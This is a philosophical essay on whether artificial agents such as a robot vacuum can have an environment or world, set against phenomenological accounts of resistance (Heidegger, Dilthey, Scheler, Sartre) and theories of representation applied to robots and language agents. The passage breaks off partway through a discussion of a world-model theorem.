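# Can artificial agents have an environment? Being in a world and representing one

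## What does it mean for something to have an environment?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in signals and acts on them. In the everyday sense, all such agents have environments, since the machines they run on are all somewhere. Philosophers and some biologists have used the word in a more demanding sense, to mean the surroundings as they matter to the one who lives in them, where a thing can be food, a threat or an obstacle. When a robot vacuum cleaner runs into a chair leg, it is far from obvious that the chair leg is an obstacle to it in that sense.

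In physical terms, a plastic shell collides with a wooden chair leg, the leg pushes back as hard as the shell pushes, and the shell stops. The same description would apply to a stone rolling into that leg.

A Roomba's bump into a chair can also be described in terms of control. In iRobot's interface specification for the Roomba 600, the left and right sides of the bumper each have one bit, 0 for no bump and 1 for bump, and the robot updates its sensor data every 15 milliseconds. When a bit changes from 0 to 1, a program reads it and reverses the wheels. Strictly, this description doesn't require a chair. The specification also lists a one-bit signal for a "virtual wall", which the robot registers when it receives a particular infrared code. A program can use this signal to make the robot turn back at a line on the floor where there is no solid object.

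Most people watching would say that the robot was trying to cross the kitchen and the chair leg was in its way. This description adds the idea of an obstacle, which the physics and the control loop leave out. A piece of wood is an obstacle only to someone who is going somewhere; to someone sitting down, the same piece of wood is a support. Everyone agrees that the robot touched the chair and that its program received a signal, but people disagree about whether a machine can ever literally meet an obstacle or whether this is only a figure of speech, like saying that a river wants to reach the sea.

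Talk of goals can be useful without settling whether a system has one, because it applies too easily. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out that an observer can explain any system with inputs and outputs as if it had a goal. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. They conclude that whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on a reference frame, a set of prior commitments that the observer brings. Their argument is informal, as they acknowledge, and they leave open how to choose a frame. If some frames are better than others for reasons that lie in the system itself, the robot may have a goal in a way that the rock does not.

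### Directedness and representation

Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of whoever has it, and asks what must be true for anything to appear to someone. Edmund Husserl founded it around 1900. The remark that the chair leg was in the robot's way is phenomenological in this sense because it describes the leg as it would be for the robot.

Husserl took over a problem from his teacher Franz Brentano, who in 1874 singled out being directed at something as the mark of everything mental. One fears a dog, for example, or remembers a street. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, which has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The entry *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the feature to a bow whose arrows one can aim at different targets. The target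 of a mental state need not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, but Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless he exists. Similarly, a person can look for a chair that someone took away yesterday, but a bumper cannot press against it.

A representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be correct or incorrect about it. A belief that the chair is by the window is a representation, and a robot's stored map of the kitchen may be one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats having intentionality and having representations as the same thing, as is common in English-speaking philosophy. That usage is unhelpful here because it makes the two equivalent by definition, and phenomenologists deny that they are. It is safer to use "intentionality" for the directedness that everyone wants to explain and "representation" for one proposed explanation of it.

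Philosophers disagree about how little it takes to represent something. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental* (Crane, 1998) describes theories that start from the sense in which smoke means fire: fire regularly causes smoke, so smoke indicates fire. The bumper bit means contact in the same sense. But smoke cannot misrepresent fire, and Crane reports that theories of this kind have had great difficulty accounting for misrepresentation. Suppose grit jams the bumper switch and the bit reads 1 in the middle of an empty floor. An engineer calls the reading false because she knows what the bit is for, but it is much less clear that anything is false for the robot.

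### Surroundings, environment, world

The English word "environment" has several meanings. The robot's surroundings, in German its *Umgebung*, are everything around it, whether or not they make any difference to it. In the kitchen, they include the chair, the tiles, the colour of the paint, the radio signals from the router and a smell of onions. A dog asleep under the table has the same surroundings, but its environment, or *Umwelt*, consists of the things that it perceives and that matter to it. These probably include the smell of onions, but hardly the colour of the paint.

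The biologist Jakob von Uexküll gave *Umwelt* its technical sense, and in *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans* (1934) he made a creature's perceptual world the starting point for understanding the creature biologically. Feiten explains in *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt* that Uexküll moved between a view from outside, on which there is one physical world, and a view from inside, on which there are as many worlds as living subjects. He used *Umwelt* for both and did not always say which he meant. Much confusion about machines also comes from mixing these two views. Someone lists what a robot's sensors can detect in a kitchen, which can be done from outside, and concludes that the kitchen appears a certain way to the robot.

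"World" is a further notion. For the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, a world is the connected whole of purposes and uses that gives individual things their meaning. In *Heidegger on Being-in-the-World*, Cerbone (2026) discusses Heidegger's example of students who see a lectern as the place where the lecturer stands because they already know their way around a university. Similarly, for a person, a chair leg belongs to a chair, which belongs at a table, where people eat.

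### The task environment

Engineers have their own exact definition, which comes from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Its usual form is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions open to the agent, and a number called the reward that the agent receives after every action. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that the next state will be s′ and the reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that still makes a difference. This is called the Markov property.

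A toy version of the kitchen needs three states: *open* (the way ahead is clear), *blocked* (a chair leg is in the way), and *docked* (the robot is at its charger and the run is over). The robot has two actions, driving and turning. The designer awards a point for each newly cleaned patch of floor and subtracts one for each step that ends against the chair.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
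|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Drive | Open | 0.8 | +1 |
| Open | Drive | Blocked | 0.1 | −1 |
| Open | Drive | Docked | 0.1 | 0 |
| Open | Turn | Open | 1 | 0 |
| Blocked | Drive | Blocked | 1 | −1 |
| Blocked | Turn | Open | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blocked | Turn | Blocked | 0.5 | −1 |

Suppose the robot follows the policy of driving when the way is open and turning when it is blocked. Write V for the total reward that it can expect from a given state until it docks. Then

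V(open) = 0.8 × (1 + V(open)) + 0.1 × (−1 + V(blocked)) + 0.1 × 0

V(blocked) = 0.5 × V(open) + 0.5 × (−1 + V(blocked))

and the solution is V(open) = 6 and V(blocked) = 5. A driving step that leaves the way open is therefore worth 1 + 6 = 7 to the robot, and one that ends against the chair leg is worth −1 + 5 = 4, so meeting the leg costs it three points of expected reward. If, once blocked, it drives into the leg again before it starts turning, it can expect 4 from there on instead of 5. A learning program can find all this out by bumping about, without anyone showing it the table.

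The chair leg is bad for this agent in the sense that touching it gives a reward of −1, but this isn't enough to show that the leg matters to the robot. A designer chose that value, and with +1 instead, the same program would learn to stay pressed against the furniture.

In such a model, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who did much to found the field, count as a general rule anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors, wheels and sensing hardware therefore usually belong to its environment, as would a person's muscles and skeleton. The reward does too, even when a chip inside the robot's casing computes it, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it. The boundary between agent and environment does not depend on what the agent knows. Someone who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works may still be unable to solve it,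 and the cube is still part of their environment.

This rule already defines a task environment by constraint, meaning limits that the agent did not set and cannot lift at will. The chair leg belongs to the robot's task environment because the program cannot change the outcome of the "blocked, drive" row. A philosopher who says that an agent needs a world that opposes it is therefore asking for something that engineers have, in one form, included in their definition from the start. That may not be the right form, however. The rule places both the robot's bumper and the chair leg in the environment, whereas a phenomenologist would say that the bumper is part of the body with which the agent meets the chair leg.

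The boundary between an agent and its environment can also vary. A modeller can describe a driver's actions as choices of destination, turns of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres or twitches of muscle, and each choice puts the boundary in a different place. Abel and colleagues recall Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, who may count the stick as part of what does the feeling or as part of what the person feels, depending on the activity. This freedom is harmless when building a controller, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to learn from the model what a machine's environment really is, because the modeller chose the boundary.

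Reinforcement learning theory also says much more about the environment than about the agent that has it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Markov decision process is the canonical mathematical model of an environment, but that there is no canonical model of an agent. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as one, because it is only one of the things an agent might be running.

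### Location, coupling and disclosure

Heidegger complained of a similar omission in section 12 of *Being and Time* (1927). He notes that people talk a great deal about man's "having an environment", and objects that this "says nothing ontologically as long as this 'having' is left indefinite". He adds that biologists constantly rely on the idea but cannot define it themselves. One can doubt that biologists are unable to define it and still accept his complaint, because "having" can mean at least three things, and the kitchen example shows that something can have an environment in one sense but not in another.

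Having an environment can mean having a location. The robot is in the kitchen in the same way that, in Heidegger's examples, water is in a glass or a coat is in a cupboard. In this sense everything with a location has surroundings, even a stone, so the robot uncontroversially has an environment.

Having an environment can also mean being coupled to it, so that each causally influences the other. Most textbook definitions of an agent describe this kind of relation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) collects several, including Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's, which counts as an agent anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser require more. Their agent is part of an environment, and senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Most of the difficulty lies in that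 last phrase, since a system can be coupled to its environment without having an agenda of its own.

A bare formal definition of coupling shows how much the idea leaves out. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from two finite sets of signals, actions and observations. An agent is a function that takes the history so far, ending in an observation, and returns probabilities for the next action. An environment is a function that takes the history so far, ending in an action, and returns probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the two sets of signals turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. Abel and colleagues also measure an agent's empowerment, which is how far its actions can shape what it later observes, and its plasticity, which is how far its observations can shape what it does. They prove that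 the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. They speculate that a system is an agent exactly when both quantities are above zero. But if the robot passes this test, so does the kitchen it is coupled to. If having an environment were only a matter of coupling, the robot would be the kitchen's environment just as the kitchen is the robot's. The symmetry is sound as information theory, but it suggests that people who say an animal has an environment mean a relation that runs in one direction.

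On the disclosure reading, the relation between a thing and its environment runs in only one direction. Something has an environment when things show up for it as, for example, a way through, a support or an obstacle. Heidegger writes that although we say a chair touches the wall, strictly it never does, even when there is no gap between them, because the wall would have to be something the chair could encounter, and a chair encounters nothing. A bumper switch like the vacuum cleaner's would couple the chair to the wall. The dispute is about whether the switch would also bring the chair any closer to touching the wall in Heidegger's sense.

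Writers on present-day AI easily move from claims about coupling to claims about disclosure. *Noosemia* (2025) observes that agents built on language models perceive and act in a loop with digital systems, then says that they enact "a world of relevance" in a digital life-world. The loop is a form of coupling, but the claim about relevance concerns disclosure and needs a separate argument. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same philosopher to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models become fluent by exploiting the traces that the world human beings live in has left in language, although the models do not live in that world themselves.

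### Two positions

The underlying disagreement is about what directedness depends on. According to the situated position, nothing can be directed at anything unless it is already in a world, at home among things that it uses, avoids and looks after. In the classic statement of this position, section 13 of *Being and Time*, Heidegger holds that knowing something is one way of being in the world and depends on already being in it. There is no inner sphere that the knower must first get out of. He says the same of merely representing a thing, and even of being wrong about it. On this view, a representation can be directed at a chair only for someone to whom chairs are already open.

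The representational position reverses the order. It holds that a state is about a chair because it represents a chair, and that a system is fully directed at its surroundings if it represents them well enough and uses the representation in what it does. On this view, being at home in a place may help a system get such representations, and may be the only way animals can get them, but it is not part of directedness itself.

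Suppose the vacuum cleaner has a complete and accurate map of the kitchen, with the chair leg marked on it. The two positions immediately differ over this map. A defender of the representational position will ask how the map gets its content, how the robot corrects it and what the robot does with it, and may be satisfied by the answers. On the situated view, the map is so far just another object in the kitchen, inside the robot as the coat is inside the cupboard, and nobody has yet explained for whom it is a map.

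## Is it resistance that gives an agent a world?

If an agent must already be in a world before it can be directed at anything, how does it get into one? A simple answer is that it meets resistance. When a baby kicks and something stops its foot, it begins to find out that there is more than itself. Philosophers defended versions of this answer well before *Being and Time*. If it is right, robots could get into a world the same way, since they often bump into things.

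### Dilthey and Scheler on the checked impulse

In 1890 the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey published an essay on the origin and justification of our belief in the reality of the external world. The old puzzle was why everyone believes in things that exist independently of their sensations, when sensations seem to be all that a mind has to go on. The physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz and the philosopher Eduard Zeller had answered that we reach the belief by thinking, or by processes equivalent to thinking. In his *Litteraturbericht* (1891), a review of the essay, Johannes Rehmke reports that Dilthey wanted to get beyond this answer because it left the external world as only a hypothesis.

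Dilthey started instead from the human being as a system of drives that press for satisfaction. Perception and thought come between stimulus and response, so interest and attention always accompany them. When something checks such a being's movement, it feels both its own impulse and the check, and for Dilthey the line between self and other begins with that contrast. The blog essay *Three models of "resistance"* (2013) includes his claim that such experiences of the will contain the entire meaning of the words "self" and "world". According to Sajvera (2023), in *Pokus o ontologickou analýzu koncepce odporu W. Diltheye*, Dilthey found these experiences in animals too and, in human beings, before birth.

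According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey*, Dilthey held that we first feel the outer world as resistance to the will rather than infer it. He was less firm about this than the summary suggests. As Daniel Dahlstrom (2002) notes in *Scheler's Critique of Heidegger's Fundamental Ontology*, Dilthey called the idea that the external world is immediately present to us a "psychological fiction". He also followed Helmholtz in accepting that thought processes play a part in the experience of resistance itself.

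The phenomenologist Max Scheler thought that this conceded too much. On his account, resistance comes before any thinking, and even before there are contents of consciousness to think about. He argued that the drives that meet resistance are involuntary, so Dilthey should not have described them as a will. These drives meet resistance inside us as well as outside, for example from a memory we cannot change.

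Scheler held that we could never grasp a thing's existence by thought alone. In a 1925 lecture, he distinguished what a thing is from the fact that it exists. What a thing is can be in the mind as well as outside it, but its existence is always outside. Someone can think of a chair down to the last scratch, and the thought will be the same whether or not there is such a chair. For Scheler, we can grasp the chair's existence only through the resistance we experience in striving and in the effort of attention.

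This is a theory of reality. At most, it explains how an agent could come up against something that does not depend on the agent. Whether it also explains how that thing can be a chair leg, or be in the way, is a separate question.

### Heidegger's argument

Heidegger was closer to this theory than his criticism of it suggests. In a lecture course of 1925, in the division called *Most Immediate Explication of Dasein* ("Dasein" is his word for the kind of being that each of us is), he quotes Scheler's remark that he has been teaching the theory for seven years, and adds that he has been doing so for seven years himself. He gives Dilthey credit for seeing early on that reality is something a whole living person experiences, with will and feelings as well as knowledge. But he denies that resistance is the original phenomenon. He makes the case again in section 43 of *Being and Time*, in the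 chapter *Care as the Being of Dasein*. Put together, the two versions run like this:

1. To meet resistance is to fail to get through.
2. Only someone who wants to get through can fail to get through.
3. Whoever wants to get through is out for something.
4. What they are out for must already be open to them as something that concerns them, however vaguely.
5. Nothing concerns anyone in isolation. It does so within a connected whole of purposes and uses, which is a world.
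6. Meeting resistance therefore presupposes a world that is already open, and no number of such meetings could open one for the first time.

In the lectures, he adds that material things never bring anything like a world into being between them, however hard they press against each other. They should if being real consisted in offering resistance. "No resistance, however great, is capable of giving something objective," he says. A glacier presses on the rock beneath it far harder than a door presses on a person leaning against it, but nothing shows up for the glacier or the rock.

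The glacier example does not by itself refute Dilthey or Scheler, who were talking about resistance to an impulse or a drive and never said that pressure between stones was enough. But it shows that they need to explain what the impulse adds, which is the subject of the numbered steps.

### How good are the steps?

The claim that meeting resistance means failing to get through is too strong, since someone wading across a river meets resistance and still reaches the other side. It only needs to say that resistance hinders, whether or not it prevents. A gust of wind that knocks someone over is a harder case, because that person was not trying to get through anything. Dilthey also speaks of the external world as exerting pressure on us, which sounds like something that could happen to a person who wants nothing. But anyone standing in the street is keeping their balance, and the gust works against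 that. If they were lying there unconscious, it would merely move them. The revised claim holds as long as we count ongoing efforts like this as attempts.

Resistance requires an attempt, almost by definition, and nobody in this debate denies it. This requirement separates resistance from constraint. A locked door constrains a sleeping prisoner, but he meets resistance only when he wakes up and tries the handle.

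The argument depends on inferring, from an agent's wanting to get through, that something it wants to get to is already open to it. Many movements have a direction without it being obvious that anything is open in this way. A seedling bends towards the light. A newborn turns its head and sucks at whatever touches its cheek, but it would be bold to claim that milk is already open to it as something worth reaching. Heidegger anticipates this difficulty in *Being and Time*. He concedes that what a drive is out for may be quite indefinite, and insists only that we must not treat this indefiniteness as if it were nothing. He then says that drive and will are forms of care, his name for an existence that is always ahead of itself, already in a world and busy with things there. Scheler complained, as Dahlstrom reports, that there was not a single line of proof for this. His complaint is fair for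 section 43, where Heidegger merely asserts it.

Even so, Heidegger can pose a dilemma for his opponents. If nothing at all is open to the newborn, even dimly, then when a blanket stops its arm, it is hard to see why this is resistance any more than the glacier's pressure on the rock is. If the newborn does feel thwarted, then it had some sense of how things were supposed to go, which is all Heidegger needs here. Dilthey's best reply is that the sense of what one was after and the sense of being thwarted arise together. People do sometimes discover what they wanted only when they fail to get it. If that can happen right at the beginning, resistance does not need anything to be open beforehand. But it does not open anything on its own either, since the impulse contributes as much as the check does.

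The weakest step in the argument is from something's being open to a whole world's being open. Heidegger's students could see a lectern as a lectern because they were familiar with universities, but a hungry animal may need no such familiarity to find a fence in its way. Heidegger gives an answer of sorts in the 1925 lectures, where he objects to Scheler's interest in how a world is present to primitive life forms. He argues that we can describe an animal's environment only by analogy with our own, so we have to start from our own. But this is a point about the order in which we come to understand things. Linguists have to reconstruct ancient unwritten languages from later ones, which does not mean that the ancient languages depended on the later ones. The argument supports the claim that something must be open for there to be resistance, but it has not shown that this must be a world in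 Heidegger's full sense.

### Scheler's rejoinder

Scheler wrote long notes on *Being and Time* in 1927, eight months before he died. That December, Heidegger spent three days at Scheler's house in Cologne, where they discussed the book in detail. The notes were first published in 1976, the year Heidegger died, and the part on section 43 appeared in English as *Reality and resistance* (1977). Dahlstrom knows of no written reply by Heidegger.

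The notes reverse the order of dependence. Scheler agrees that being a self and having a world belong together, but he thinks this is because both grow out of meeting resistance, overcoming it, and then looking at what has come about. Before that there is only a certain sense of space and time, which comes with being alive and able to change. Sajvera describes the process as a rhythm in which resistance repeatedly starts and stops. This improves on the bare idea of a check, since hardly anyone notices the constant pressure of the air until it changes.

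Scheler also argues that the moods Heidegger builds on presuppose resistance. For Heidegger, anxiety discloses the world as a world, and he distinguishes it sharply from fear of any particular thing. Scheler replies that anxiety is directed at the resistance the unknown might offer us, and that it arises from a surplus of unsatisfied urges. On this view, someone who had never been thwarted would have nothing to be anxious about. This is persuasive as an account of anxiety in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that it extends to care. Scheler himself complains that Heidegger defines care so formally that the definition would fit hope equally well. But if the definition is that formal, it also covers simply wanting something, so care cannot be merely a reaction to not getting what one wants.

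His own alternative causes him more trouble. He says that *eros*, love in a very broad sense that includes the urges of the body, first turns us towards things and opens the world to us. But then something has already drawn the agent towards it before the agent meets any resistance. This is very nearly Heidegger's fourth step, with *eros* in place of "care".

Heidegger and Scheler disagree partly about words. Dahlstrom distinguishes four things that "world" can mean in Heidegger, ranging from the totality of things that exist to the worldliness that belongs to our own way of existing. Heidegger can grant that things in the world are independent of us while denying that their resistance explains how they come to be open to us. Scheler said he knew worldliness only as an idea, not as a phenomenon. Even with the terms clarified, they still disagree about whether anything can be in the way of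 a living drive that has no understanding of purposes and uses.

### Sartre's crag

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre argued that resistance and purpose depend on each other. He borrowed the phrase "coefficient of adversity" from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard and used it for how much things resist us. A crag is an obstacle to someone who wants to move it and a help to someone who wants to see the view from the top. To a traveller who is only admiring the landscape, it is only beautiful or ugly. Sartre thinks the crag is neutral in itself and only an end that someone pursues makes it adverse or helpful, so up to this point he agrees with Heidegger.

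But the end does not settle everything. Of two crags someone wants to climb, one may turn out to be climbable and the other not, and the climber has no say in which. Sartre attributes this to a residue that belongs to the crag itself. He also argues that there could be no projects without things that resist us, so a free being can exist only in a world that resists it. If conceiving of an end were enough to bring it about, wishing would be no different from acting, and we would live as if in a dream, where the possible is not distinct from the real.

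For Sartre, obstacles depend on projects, and projects depend on a world that can obstruct them. This circularity is harmless, because two things can exist while depending on each other, as buyers and sellers do. But it means Sartre has not explained how the two arise, which is what Dilthey and Scheler wanted to know.

Sartre's point about dreams is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the word "resists" suggests. It shows that there must be a gap between conceiving of an end and reaching it, and a delay would be enough to create one. Someone who wants sweet tea has to wait for the sugar to dissolve. The sugar is hardly opposing them, but they cannot make it dissolve just by wanting it to. Sartre has shown that an agent must run up against some constraint in pursuing its ends, but that constraint may be as mild as having to wait.

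### Sufficient, necessary, or the source?

People who say that an agent needs a world that pushes back may mean that resistance is sufficient for having a world, that it is necessary, or that it is what a world is built from. Heidegger's argument affects each claim very differently.

If "resistance" means pressure, Heidegger has refuted the claim that it is sufficient for having a world, because the glacier and the rock have plenty of pressure and no world. If it means a check that an agent experiences in trying to do something, it is sufficient on his view, because he holds that there can be no such check without a world. But such a check shows that the agent already has a world; it doesn't give the agent one. Resistance in this second sense would be excellent evidence that a machine has a world, but a collision alone is not evidence of such resistance.

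Heidegger's argument that resistance needs a world leaves open whether a world also needs resistance. He does say that resisting is only one characteristic of reality among others, but it could still be an indispensable one. The claim that resistance is necessary still needs an argument, and Sartre's is a reasonable start. How plausible the claim is depends on how much it demands. A cook who works for an hour without a hitch has not lost her world, so the claim cannot require constant resistance; at most, it can require that things could go wrong. If a memory that the agent cannot change at will also counts as resistance, as it did for Scheler, the claim becomes very hard to deny, but it then means little more than that a world cannot be entirely of the agent's own making.

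Heidegger's argument counts strongly against the claim that an agent with nothing open to it acquires a world by meeting resistance. The only way around the argument is to suggest that wanting and being thwarted arise together, and even then resistance is only half of the source. A more modest claim survives, that an agent to whom very little is open comes to have a much richer world by running into things. A toddler who wants a shiny spoon, for example, finds out that tables have edges, that drawers stick and that some things are too heavy to lift. Heidegger himself allows that experiences of resistance determine how far, and in what direction, we discover things within the world. Much of what Scheler says about self and world developing together could be true on this more modest view. The argument does not establish how little can be open to the agent at the start.

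### What a blocked wheel lacks

There is pressure when a robot vacuum cleaner runs into a chair leg, but a heavier robot with a stronger motor would produce more pressure and be no closer to having met an obstacle. The bumper switch signals contact, which is useful for control, but a robot that wasn't trying to get anywhere could produce the same signal.

A person can find a red light or a closed office in their way, though neither pushes on them. The Roomba's "virtual wall" does not push on the robot either. So more solid contact will not supply whatever the blocked wheel lacks.

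Following Heidegger's steps, the first thing to add is an attempt. A robot that reverses whenever its bumper closes does the same thing wherever it was heading. A robot returning to its charger, by contrast, plans a path, runs into the chair leg, plans another path around it, and stops when it arrives. The leg affects this run because it stands between the robot and the charger. If someone moved the charger to the near side of the chair, the leg would make no difference. Abel and colleagues could still say that calling the charger a goal depends on the observer's frame of reference. But that description has much more support here than it does for the rock that "wants" to roll downhill, because a rock that hits a tree does not look for another way down. In this functional sense, the chair leg is an obstacle to the robot's return.

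The toy model of the kitchen also gives a measure of how adverse the leg is. With the rewards as the designer set them, a driving step that ends against the leg lowers the robot's expected reward by three points. If she removed every penalty for contact and changed nothing else, the step would lower it by only one point, for the patch of floor that the robot failed to clean. The leg's coefficient of adversity therefore varies with the rewards, just as that of Sartre's crag varies with the traveller. But Sartre's travellers pursue ends of their own, whereas the designer wrote the robot's reward.

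The origin of a goal may not be decisive, since people get many of their goals from their parents and from evolution. On Heidegger's argument, the test is whether the charger is open to the robot as something worth reaching, and a number in a reward table does not show that it is. Scheler would look for an urge that can go unsatisfied, such as hunger, but a flat battery will stop the robot without giving it such an urge.

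The robot does store the charger's position in a map, and its program compares this with the robot's own position and acts on the difference. Whether this makes the charger the robot's goal, and the chair leg a real obstacle to reaching it, depends on whether representing a goal is enough for having one.

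## Is it enough for an agent to represent its world?

On the representational view, a robot has its charger as a goal if it steers by a stored position of the charger and corrects that position when the charger is somewhere else. This requires the stored position to represent the charger in the robot's own operation, not just for an engineer who looks at the map on a screen. The view therefore needs a theory of what makes an inner state represent something.

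### What makes a mark on a map wrong

Such a theory has to allow for error, since a state that could not be incorrect would not be a representation. Suppose the robot marks its map wherever its bumper switch closes, and its route planner steers around every mark. Usually the marks record chair legs. One day grit jams the switch in the middle of an empty floor. The robot makes a mark there and steers around the empty spot for the rest of the week. Most people would say that the map is wrong, but explaining why is surprisingly hard.

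On the simplest causal theory, a mark stands for whatever regularly causes marks. Since both legs and grit cause them, a mark means "leg or grit", and the one on the empty floor is true. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a solution in the 1980s, which is that the mark stands for the cause that does not depend on the other. Grit produces marks only because legs do. If legs had no effect on the switch, nobody would have connected it to the map, and grit would have no effect on the map either, but legs would still produce marks if no grit had ever got in. The mark therefore means "leg", which is the right answer, but in the robot's case the dependence holds only because an engineer had a purpose in connecting the switch.

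Teleological theories start from purposes. A heart is for pumping blood, even when it fails to, because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Ruth Millikan applied this idea to representations by looking at whatever uses them. The planner's detours have been useful only when there was something solid at the marked spot, so a mark is supposed to correspond to something solid, and the mark on the empty floor is false. Fred Dretske looked instead at what a state indicated when learning gave it control over behaviour. Nicholas Shea also counts learning from feedback as a source of such functions, so a robot that had learned by trial and error to steer around its marks would have a function that no engineer wrote into it.

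These theories face two objections. The detours would have been equally useful whether the marks meant chair legs, solid things or places where driving wastes time, so it is unclear which of these they mean. On these theories, an exact copy of the robot that came together by chance would also have a map about nothing, because the copy would have no history, even though it drove the same routes. Some philosophers find this absurd, while others accept it.

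The distances between the marks on the map also match the distances between the things in the kitchen, so the robot can work out a route it has never driven. According to structural theories, this match makes the map a map of the kitchen, and an error is a place where the match fails. But a map can match other places too. Suppose the flat downstairs has the same layout, plus a table leg exactly where the robot made its false mark. The map fits the downstairs kitchen better, but it is still a mistaken map of the upstairs one. So something besides the match must determine which kitchen the map represents, such as where the marks came from or what the robot does with them. Shea therefore holds that a structural match gives a state content only if the system uses the match to carry out its functions.

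Daniel Dennett held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that people can predict well by assuming beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes him as saying that such a system "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". By this standard, the robot vacuum cleaner has a false belief, because it swerves as a sensible agent would if it believed there was a leg in the way, and there is no leg. To keep thermometers from counting as believers, Dennett added that talk of beliefs must explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. It is doubtful that the vacuum cleaner passes this test, because anyone who has read its program can predict the swerve without mentioning beliefs.

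All of these theories except the simplest causal one can account for the error, but each needs something besides the mark itself, whether a pattern of dependence, a history, a use or a way of behaving. On most of them, a perfect map that nothing in the robot ever consulted would not represent the kitchen. The defender of the situated view who compared the map to a coat in a cupboard is therefore right about a map that is never used, but the dispute is over a map in use.

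### Agents with beliefs written in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use theories of this kind to argue that some existing machines have beliefs and desires. They consider language agents, which consist of a language model inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory and adds what it observes to a "memory stream" of English sentences. The language model rates how important these memories are, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise. One resident's backstory included the goal of giving a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked what they would like to do there and worked their answers into its plans.

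On Dennett's theory, and on theories that treat a belief as a disposition to act in certain ways, this is good evidence of a desire to hold a party. Little else connects the day's conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then turn to Fodor's more demanding account, which requires inner states that can be true or false, have causal powers, and behave roughly as common sense says beliefs and desires do. They argue that the sentences in the memory stream meet all three conditions, and that the agents have a language of thought, English. They acknowledge that the agents may not qualify on some other theories. If belief partly consists in a disposition to have certain conscious experiences, the agents may at best be borderline believers. And if mental states are whatever plays the roles that psychologists discover in human beings, agents built so differently may have none.

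The first of Fodor's conditions is too easy to meet in this case. A shopping list in a drawer can also be true or false, because people who read English have given its words their meaning. We have to show that the sentences mean something in the agent's own operation. There is some evidence that they do. If someone added the false sentence "The café is closed" to the memory stream, we would expect the agent to move the party elsewhere, as a person with that false belief would. The language model responds this way because it learned from text that people wrote, but that does not make the meaning any less the agent's own, since children also get their words from other people.

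Having representations and acting on them may still not be enough to make something an agent. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent also needs ways of keeping its goals from undermining one another. Theories like Dennett's already include this requirement, since nobody can predict behaviour from beliefs and desires unless the behaviour is coherent, but theories that treat representations as real inner states do not, because each state could have its content independently of the rest. Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants both food and their friends' respect. If the person gave up food for respect at one moment and respect for food at the next, they would end up with little of either.

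A robot with a flawless map could fail in the same way. Suppose it sets off for its charger, turns back when it detects dust, sets off again when its battery reading drops, and repeats this until it runs out of power in the hallway. Each move was right for its goal at that moment, but it is hard to say what the robot was trying to do. Shea treats unity of purpose as a matter of degree, and points out that people are often incoherent too. He also thinks agents need more unity as their ways of pursuing goals become more complex, because one action can then undermine another in more ways.

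### The world-model theorem

On the representational view described so far, an agent may have a model of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents of a certain kind must have one. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state will lead to each possible next state. Their result goes against the idea, popularised by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that intelligent behaviour does not require such models.

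The theorem assumes a task environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, every state can be reached from every other, and the agent observes the state exactly. Rewards play no part. Instead, someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals such as getting free of the chair leg, then reaching the sink, then reaching the charger. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal up to depth n it must satisfy

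P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is its failure rate. There are no assumptions about how the agent learned or how it works inside, except that it does not choose its actions at random.

The proof shows how to read the probabilities off the agent's choices. In the toy kitchen, turning when blocked frees the robot with probability 0.5. The theorem does not apply if the run ends at the charger, so in this version the robot can leave the charger again. An observer who does not know the probability can give the robot an either-or goal that involves going to the chair leg and turning there ten times in all, returning each time it comes free. If the robot's first move, before it starts this task, is to drive, it must come free at most k times. If its first move is to turn, it must come free more than k times. The observer repeats this for k = 0, 1,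 2 and so on, and notes where the robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k".

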